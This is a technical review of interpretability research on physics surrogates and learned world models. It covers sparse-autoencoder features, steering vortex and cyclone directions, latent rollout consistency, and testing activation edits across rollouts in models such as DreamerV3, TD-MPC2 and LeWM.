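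Some directions also worked in systems that weren't used to find them. The vortex direction increased swirling in a simulation of colliding gases, at the shock fronts where vortices are likely to form. In a simulation of two reacting chemicals, where there is no fluid to swirl, it turned moving spots into spirals. "Rotation" may therefore be a better name than "vortex". Alternatively, the intervention may have shifted the chemical system into another of its usual patterns, since the same equations produce spirals at other settings.

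The evidence is pictures, with no numerical score and no comparison with random pushes of the same size. That comparison matters because fast shear flows are unstable, and almost any disturbance can start a vortex in one. Fear and colleagues found that a small push was enough when the flow was already close to forming vortices, while a flow far from that point needed a push so strong that it distorted the velocity and pressure. A random disturbance would not easily explain why the opposite push removes vortices, or why the speed direction makes shock fronts move faster. But the opposite push sometimes inverted the pressure pattern instead of flattening it. Fear and colleagues leave open whether the steered flows are physically realistic.

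In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle block of Walrus and obtained 22,528 features. That was too many to inspect by hand, so they ranked the features by how closely each one's total activity followed the flow's enstrophy, a measure of its local rotation. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over one simulation.

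They then shuffled the enstrophy values in time 100 times to see what correlations chance would produce. Only 1% of the shuffled correlations exceeded 0.30, compared with about 10% of the real ones (one of their captions gives 6%). Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that enstrophy doesn't single out the important features. The link may be even weaker than these figures suggest, because enstrophy tends to fall steadily in this kind of flow, so any feature that fades during the simulation will correlate with it, whatever the feature represents. Shuffling removes this trend, so it can't show how much of the correlation comes from the trend alone.

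The features were no easier to name from their maps. At time step 15, one feature covered the same bands of fluid in two simulations, and another covered the bands in between. This resemblance disappeared in later snapshots. In a third simulation, even the highest-ranked features had no clear pattern. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald can't tell whether this is due to Walrus, the choice of block or the autoencoder.

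The two studies are compatible. They examined different blocks, and an average over many simulations can yield a usable direction even if no single feature in a dictionary follows the rotation throughout. Fear and colleagues also had a much easier task because they knew what they were looking for.

### Moving a flow forward in time

Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, almost completely avoided naming features. They worked with a model that predicts fluid flow past a cylinder, where vortices break away at regular intervals. Such a model can predict the right vortices at the wrong time, and they wanted to correct the timing without retraining the model.

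They searched the activations for pairs of features that oscillate at the same rate, a quarter of a cycle apart, like a cosine and a sine. If the two values are cos θ and sin θ, rotating the pair by an angle φ gives

cos θ · cos φ − sin θ · sin φ = cos(θ + φ)

cos θ · sin φ + sin θ · cos φ = sin(θ + φ)

which is the same oscillation, further along in its cycle. The experimenters let φ vary smoothly over time and chose it to bring the flow as close as possible to a target. The target was the model's own prediction shifted by eight frames, about a third of a cycle. They measured success by the share of the squared error that the edit removed.

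| Edit | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|
| Rotating pairs of sparse autoencoder features | 26.1% |
| Rotating pairs of principal components | 16.0% |
| Rotating pairs of the model's own units | 4.1% |
| Adding a constant to single autoencoder features | 0.0% |
| Multiplying single features by a constant | −118.6% |
| Holding single features at a constant value | −494.1% |

Autoencoder features were the best of the three representations at every setting Hu and colleagues tried. This supports the claim that a sparse dictionary separates the rhythm of the vortices from the rest of the flow better than the units do. However, they tested only one flow and chose the settings on the same simulation they used for the final scores. The correction was also modest, since even the best edit left an error 0.99 times the typical size of the target signal.

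The failures show why methods for static concepts may not work for motion. Multiplying an oscillation changes its size but not its timing, and holding it at a constant value removes it. But the figure for multiplication probably overstates the problem. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing and would have scored 0%, so a properly optimised multiplier should never have done worse.

### What a name has to predict

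A feature's name implies a prediction about examples that the person who chose it has not seen. A feature named "cyclone" should activate on next year's hurricanes and stay inactive on ordinary storms. The examples that activate the feature most strongly can't test that prediction, because the name was based on them. A fair test has to include examples that activate the feature weakly or not at all.

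As with units and probe directions, researchers also need to test how editing a feature changes the output, and compare that change with the effect of equally large edits elsewhere.

| Feature | Match beyond the strongest examples | Effect on the model's output | Comparison with other edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclones (MacMillan and Ouellette) | Yes, F1 of 0.48 | Yes, stronger or weaker storms | None reported |
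| Cyclones (Liu and colleagues) | Yes, in five dictionaries | No test | None |
| Sea ice (MacMillan and Ouellette) | Seasonal correlation only | No test | None |
| Vortices (Fear and colleagues) | Yes, by eye, in other systems | Yes, by eye | None reported |
| Enstrophy (Rosenfeld and Sonnewald) | No, the patterns dissolve | No test | None |
| Vortex rhythm (Hu and colleagues) | Chosen by timing, without a name | Yes, 26.1% of the error removed | Yes, other representations did worse |

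The cyclone feature's name is the closest to being justified, but it still needs a comparison with other features, which would take little compute. Only 32 features are active at any point in the storm, so an experimenter could rerun the forecast for Hurricane Ida, scaling each of the others in turn by the same amount. If several of them strengthened the hurricane just as much, "cyclone" would be too specific a name for what the edit changed.

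## Whether a readable state shows how the model predicts

Labels on units, directions and dictionary features describe a network's activations at one step. A dynamics model also has a rule that turns one state into the next, and that rule can be wrong even if every label is correct. For example, even a well-tested cyclone feature in GraphCast doesn't show how the model computes where the cyclone goes next.

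A probe can read an airplane's position perfectly from a model's latent state even if the model predicts the airplane's motion badly. As long as real frames arrive, the encoder updates the state from each one, which keeps the position accurate. If the model has learned a rule that makes every airplane too slow, the error becomes visible only when the frames stop and the model has to continue from its own predictions.

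### What makes a model faithful

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the limits of latent world models*, turn this objection into a definition. Let s be the true state of the scene, a the action and f the true rule, so that the next state is f(s, a). Let r(s) be the latent state that the encoder produces for s, and let f̂ be the rule that the model has learned. The model is faithful if

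f̂( r(s), a ) = r( f(s, a) ) for every state and action

and if no two different states have the same latent state. The equation means that encoding the scene and then predicting gives the same result as waiting for the scene to change and then encoding it.

If a ball at position 30 moves 4 pixels per step, an encoder that doubles position and velocity represents it as (60, 8). After one step the ball is at 34, which the encoder represents as (68, 8), so a faithful prediction rule must turn (60, 8) into (68, 8). A rule that copies its input gives (60, 8) and fails, even though a probe that halves the numbers recovers position and velocity perfectly from every encoded observation.

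Requiring different states to have different codes rules out encoders whose codes are easy to predict because they discard information. An encoder that kept only the ball's velocity would always give 8 for a ball rolling at constant speed, so the model could predict the code perfectly without representing where the ball is.

A model can be faithful without readable units. For example, its encoder could store the sum and difference of position and velocity (34 and 26). *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) discusses unreadable units in joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict features instead of images. Under idealised assumptions, one kind of JEPA training determines the latent state only up to a rotation, so each number in it may mix several properties of the scene. In the paper's example, a robot should slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife,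 but one latent number mixes the positions of both, so changing it also moves the knife.

To fix this, they choose the rotation in which each latent number affects as few parts of the observation as possible. They prove that this separates the properties if no two properties affect exactly the same parts and some technical conditions hold. The rotation leaves the model's predictions as accurate as before, so readable units don't show that the model's dynamics are faithful.

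### Latent rollout consistency

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure the accuracy of the learned rule by latent rollout consistency (LRC). They encode the start of a recorded episode, give the model the recorded actions and let it predict H steps without new observations. They then compare the predicted latent state with the one that the encoder infers from what actually happened. Their formula averages R² over the coordinates of the latent state, weighted by how much each coordinate varies, which simplifies to

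LRC(H) = 1 − Σ ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ ‖z − z̄‖²

where z is the inferred latent state at step H, ẑ is the predicted one, z̄ is the average of z over all episodes, and the sums run over episodes. If the inferred values in three episodes are 2, 4 and 6 and the model predicts 3, 4 and 5, the squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average to 8, so the LRC is 0.75. A faithful model scores 1, or 100%, at every horizon.

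A high LRC alone is not enough, because an encoder that keeps only a constant speed would make prediction trivial. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also train probes to check how much of the physical state the latent state contains. LRC also gives more weight to larger values, so if a model stores position in large numbers and velocity in small ones, its LRC mostly reflects position. Comparisons between models that scale their latent states differently are therefore rough.

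### Perfect readings with faulty dynamics

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider constructed three cases to show that probes can miss a faulty rule. The cases use CartPole, a simulated task in which a moving cart has to swing a hinged pole upright, and involve no learned model. A planner tries 50 random action sequences in a copy of the simulator, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and repeats. The experimenters add noise to either the simulator copy or the encoder, at 15 levels with three runs per level.

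| State and noise | Reading the true state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain state, noisy dynamics | Perfect | Falls as LRC falls |
| Scrambled but recoverable state, noisy dynamics | Poor for a linear probe, perfect for a nonlinear one | Falls as LRC falls |
| Scrambled state, noisy encoder, exact dynamics | Stays high | Can stay high while LRC collapses |

With the plain state, the probes' R² is 1 at every noise level, even as the planner's rewards fall, so a researcher who checked only the probes would find nothing wrong. R² has to be 1 here because the planner's representation is the true state. The result proves that a probe can read the state perfectly even when the model's dynamics are bad, but it doesn't show how often trained networks have this fault.

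A low LRC can come from the encoder, the rule or both. With the noisy encoder, the rule is exact, but small errors in the starting state grow during the rollout. The planner can still do well, and is probably less affected by these errors because it encodes a new observation before each decision.

### Rollouts from three trained models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested three kinds of trained model. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards. TD-MPC2 also learns from rewards but doesn't reconstruct observations. LeWM (LeWorldModel) is a small JEPA that learns only to predict its own next latent state, and the experimenters add a planner after training.

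The tasks were CartPole, Pendulum (swinging a pendulum upright) and Reacher (touching a target with a two-jointed arm). For each task, every model was trained on images and, separately, on the true physical variables, with four random seeds each. Each test set had 1,000 episodes of 100 steps with random actions.

Probes could read the physical state fairly well. Relative to a control probe trained on shuffled labels, their errors were mostly 0–7% for positions and 3–22% for velocities. Yet the rollouts of all three image-trained models drifted from the true CartPole trajectory within 30 control steps. The paper gives the 30 steps as 0.6 seconds of simulated time in one place and 0.3 seconds in another.

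The table shows CartPole results after 10 predicted steps, including an experiment in which the encoder also received the true velocities. The models got no velocities during the rollout.

| | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRC, trained on true state | 95.2% | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| LRC, trained on images | 63.8% | 29.6% | 96.7% |
| LRC, images plus true velocities | 37.9% | 80.8% | 99.6% |
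| Velocity error, images | 9.5% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Velocity error, images plus true velocities | 8.1% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

A probe can read velocity about equally well from all three image-trained models, but their LRC ranges from 29.6% to 96.7%. Differences in how the models scale their latent states may account for some of this range. Still, the velocity probe gives little indication of which model's rollouts will stay consistent.

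Inaccurate velocities explain some of the drift, so drift alone doesn't prove that a model has learned the wrong rule. An error of 0.4 pixels per step becomes 12 pixels after 30 steps, even if the rule for updating the position is exact. Supplying the true velocities greatly improved TD-MPC2 and slightly improved LeWM, which was already close to 100%. It did not help DreamerV3, possibly because the velocities reached only the part of the model that processes real observations.

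LeWM also illustrates why LRC needs a second measure. When it received a single image, from which it could not infer velocity, its velocity error rose to 130%, worse than the shuffled control. Its LRC after 10 steps was still 79.4%, presumably because positions change little in that time.

In another experiment, the models received the true CartPole variables after a fixed network had scrambled them. LeWM's planner solved the task with zero or one layer of scrambling but failed with two or three, and LRC fell along with the reward. Because the scrambling was reversible, the input still contained all the information needed. The failure therefore suggests that training does not reliably find a representation in which the dynamics are easy to learn.

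### Why reward is a poor substitute

Task rewards did not reveal the inaccurate rollouts. On CartPole, a version of TD-MPC2 that received one image plus the true velocities earned 865, almost as much as the 878 earned by the version trained on the true state. But its LRC after 30 steps was only 5.0%, compared with 83.4% for the other version. By contrast, LeWM trained on images earned only 151 despite an LRC of 96.7% after 10 steps, probably because swinging up the pole requires planning much further ahead.

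Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 can learn shortcuts that suffice for one task, or that the networks that choose and evaluate actions compensate for errors in the dynamics. LeWM has no such networks, so its planner depends on the rollout. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them directly.

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 may also have scored low partly because the random test actions led to unfamiliar situations. Both learned from their own attempts at the tasks, whereas half of LeWM's training episodes came from the same kind of random policy as the test. But the versions trained on the true state did well on the same recordings, so unfamiliarity probably does not explain all of the low scores.

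The abstract's claim that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics is too broad if it includes the models trained on the true state. On CartPole, the version of LeWM trained on the true state had an LRC of 99.9% after 30 steps and scored 757, a high score according to the paper. The evidence for the claim is much stronger for models that have to learn from images.

### Video models without a separate state

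Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider exclude generative video models, which they consider conceptually very different from the models they tested. Their results therefore say nothing directly about large video generators. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models*, explain one important difference. Their paper is a survey and does not test any edits. They describe models such as DreamerV3 as updating a compact state with each action, whereas most large video models predict the next observation O from the earlier ones and the action A:

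O(t+1) ~ P( O(t+1) | O(1), …, O(t), A(t) )

In these video models, the state is the history of frames. Encoding what happened mostly means keeping the real frames, so LRC becomes an ordinary comparison of predicted and real video and would no longer test a separate internal rule.

Some newer video models keep a compact state. VideoSSM, for instance, stores a summary of earlier frames in a recurrent part of the network, and an experimenter could edit this summary or compare it with later ones. Other generators produce all the frames of a clip together, with information flowing both backwards and forwards in time, so an experimenter can't change the state between two frames and observe the effect on later frames.

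LRC is also hard to apply to worlds with random events, even if the model has a separate state. All three tasks in the study are deterministic, so each sequence of actions has one correct future. In Pac-Man, a good model may predict a ghost turning left when the recorded ghost turned right, and LRC would count this as an error. The comparison would need to account for all the likely futures, for example by checking whether the model predicts left turns about as often as they happen in the game.

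### One edit, repeated edits and edited frames

Editing the state tests the learned rule more directly than reading the state does. In a model that generates single images, an experimenter can ablate a unit and look at the resulting image. In a rollout, what the test measures depends on when the experimenter makes the edit.

A single edit to the latent state can show whether the edited part affects later predictions. Suppose a ball moves 4 pixels to the right per step, and an experimenter adds 10 pixels to its latent position at one step. If the model carries the change forward, the ball stays 10 pixels ahead of its original course. If the model recomputes the position from earlier frames, the ball soon returns to that course.

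Repeating the edit at every step tests how well an experimenter can control the output. If the model carries each change forward, the ball will be 10, then 20, then 30 pixels ahead. If the model discards each change after one step, the ball will stay 10 pixels ahead, which could easily be mistaken for a successful edit. In the hurricane experiment on GraphCast, MacMillan and Ouellette scaled the cyclone feature at all 40 forecast steps. The experiment shows that the feature affects the forecast, but not whether GraphCast would have kept the storm stronger after a single edit.

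An experimenter can also edit the predicted frame before the model receives it as input. This shows how the model responds to a changed observation and doesn't require knowledge of the model's units. But the earlier frames are unchanged, so an edit meant to change only the ball's position also changes its apparent velocity. If the experimenter moves the ball 10 pixels to the right in the newest frame, it appears to have moved 14 pixels in one step instead of 4, and the model may predict that it will continue at that speed.

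### The same change in the simulator

A correct edit should make the model predict what the real system would do after the same change. The experimenter can make the same change in a simulator, as in the tests by Brodjian and colleagues, but a rollout has to be compared with the simulator at every step.

Checking that a moved ball stays displaced by the same distance isn't enough, because moving it can also change when it bounces. A ball that starts at position 30 and travels 4 pixels per step hits a wall at 50 after five steps. If it is moved to 38, it hits the wall after three.

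| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ball | 30 | 34 | 38 | 42 | 46 | 50 |
| Moved ball | 38 | 42 | 46 | 50 | 46 | 42 |

At step 4 both balls are at 46 but moving in opposite directions. A model that kept the moved ball 8 pixels ahead would put it inside the wall. The edit should change when the ball bounces. It should also change any objects the ball hits, but not unrelated ones.

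*Do-JEPA* (2026) compares actions by saving a simulator's full state, including its random-number generator, and running it forward twice with different actions. The difference between the two encoded outcomes is the target for the difference between the model's two predictions. Saving the generator's state would solve the problem of the ghosts in Pac-Man, because chance events that don't depend on the action would be the same in both runs. But the comparison can only reveal effects that occur during the simulation. If neither action makes one object hit another, it provides no evidence about collisions.

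*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* comes closest to the full test with its velocity edits, because it makes the same change in the simulator and compares all twelve predicted steps with the simulator's trajectory.

Before doing this, they showed the model an observation with the changed velocity and checked that it could predict the new course. If a model can't predict the altered scene even after observing it, a failed edit is only weak evidence that the experimenter found the wrong directions. The same procedure was fitted only to changes in horizontal or vertical velocity, but it also worked when the experimenters changed both for one object, which suggests it captured more than a collection of separate examples. However, it needs the true positions and velocities to calculate each edit, and the experimenters tested only moderate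 changes at a few moments in the episodes.

### What happens after the editing stops

For models that learn from images, the best evidence comes from Yao and colleagues. In each test, a model predicted four frames, then the experimenters edited its activations while it predicted the fifth and let it continue for eight steps without further editing. An unedited copy used the same actions and random numbers, so the difference in accuracy between the two copies measured the effect of the edit.

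The table shows the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from replacing the activations with those computed from the real observation. The first number in each cell is the gain in the edited frame, and the second is the average gain over the following eight frames. The tasks use different measures of accuracy, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Model | Crafter | Cartpole | CoinRun |
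|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 15.23, then 10.76 | 5.97, then 9.01 | 7.62, then 4.14 |
| DreamerV3 | 2.71, then 1.24 | 0.52, then 0.92 | 1.06, then 1.20 |
| STORM | 8.32, then 3.62 | 12.05, then 8.90 | 6.17, then 3.35 |

All nine corrections had some lasting benefit, but in six cases the later gain was smaller than the immediate one. In one example from STORM's version of CoinRun, replacing the activations raised terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% in the unedited copy. Scoring only the edited frame would have greatly overstated the lasting benefit. Some of the decline may be due to new terrain coming into view that the corrected activations did not describe.

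These corrections replace whole sets of activations, so they don't identify a concept. The two edits based on linear probes that had clearly improved the edited frame also improved the next eight frames, by an average of 2.25 points for DIAMOND on CoinRun (down from 3.05) and 2.06 for STORM on Crafter (down from 2.17). Most of the other edits that Yao and colleagues fitted to data had small effects, many of which could have been zero.

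To find which part of each model carried a correction forward, they also reset one component at a time to its unedited value after the edit and measured how much of the gain disappeared. The newest generated frame carried the correction in DIAMOND, the recurrent memory carried it in DreamerV3, and both carried it in STORM.

The same label can therefore mean different things in different models. A DIAMOND unit that matches "ball" influences later frames mainly by changing the picture DIAMOND receives as its next input. To learn how DreamerV3 keeps track of the ball, an experimenter has to examine its recurrent memory as well as the part that produces the current prediction.

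Most editing methods optimise only the frame being edited, which may be why their effects fade. Yao and colleagues instead trained one method on the results of four later steps. This improved the lasting effect most clearly for DIAMOND on Cartpole, and only somewhat on the other tasks. Training on later steps is a sensible way to look for directions that matter to prediction, though an edit that improves later frames may not have a simple meaning.

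### Edits measured outside the rollout

Researchers have also edited dynamics models without checking the predicted future. In the NeurIPS workshop paper *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025) searched for the parts of DreamerV3 that store and use memories. They found small subnetworks that preserved full task performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. Editing the model through these subnetworks changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 90% of cases on average.

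This is good evidence that a small part of DreamerV3 can control what the agent does. It is weaker evidence about how the model predicts, because DreamerV3 can get high rewards even when its rollouts are inaccurate. To connect the subnetworks to prediction, one would have to edit a fact stored in the model's state, let the model run without new observations and check whether the predicted scene changed to match.

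orikabeli, in *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, reports an informal attempt to edit LeWM. The task was Push-T, in which a round arm pushes a T-shaped block. Small networks could read the positions of both objects and the block's angle almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.984. Pushing the activations along a fitted direction moved the arm's apparent position, but no method moved the block without moving the arm nearly as much.

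The likely reason, according to orikabeli, is that the block moves in the training data only when the arm pushes it. The proposed test, retraining with the two objects placed independently, has not been run. The block's horizontal position was already fairly readable in the first of the encoder's 12 layers (R² of 0.73), but edits became selective only around layer 10. The same layers were best for reading and for editing, but a property could be readable in many earlier layers where edits had little selective effect. The evidence comes from only ten frames, and orikabeli edited the encoder but not the predictor, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a rollout.

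WorldModelLens, a toolkit built by Challagundla and colleagues, could make rollout tests easier. An experimenter can use it to change a named activation at one time step or over a range of steps, then replay a recorded episode with that change and see how the predicted future differs. The same commands should work for DreamerV3, IRIS and several other models, which would help experimenters compare single and repeated edits across architectures.

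Challagundla and colleagues have so far demonstrated the toolkit in depth only on I-JEPA, which predicts missing parts of still images and takes no actions, so the demonstration doesn't test rollout edits. The software is also at an early stage, and some of its versions of published models are reimplementations that don't load the original trained weights. One of the toolkit's standard scores measures how much of a damaged output an edit restores, but limits the result to between 0 and 1. In a rollout test, an edit that made the predicted future worse would score 0, the same as an edit that had no effect.
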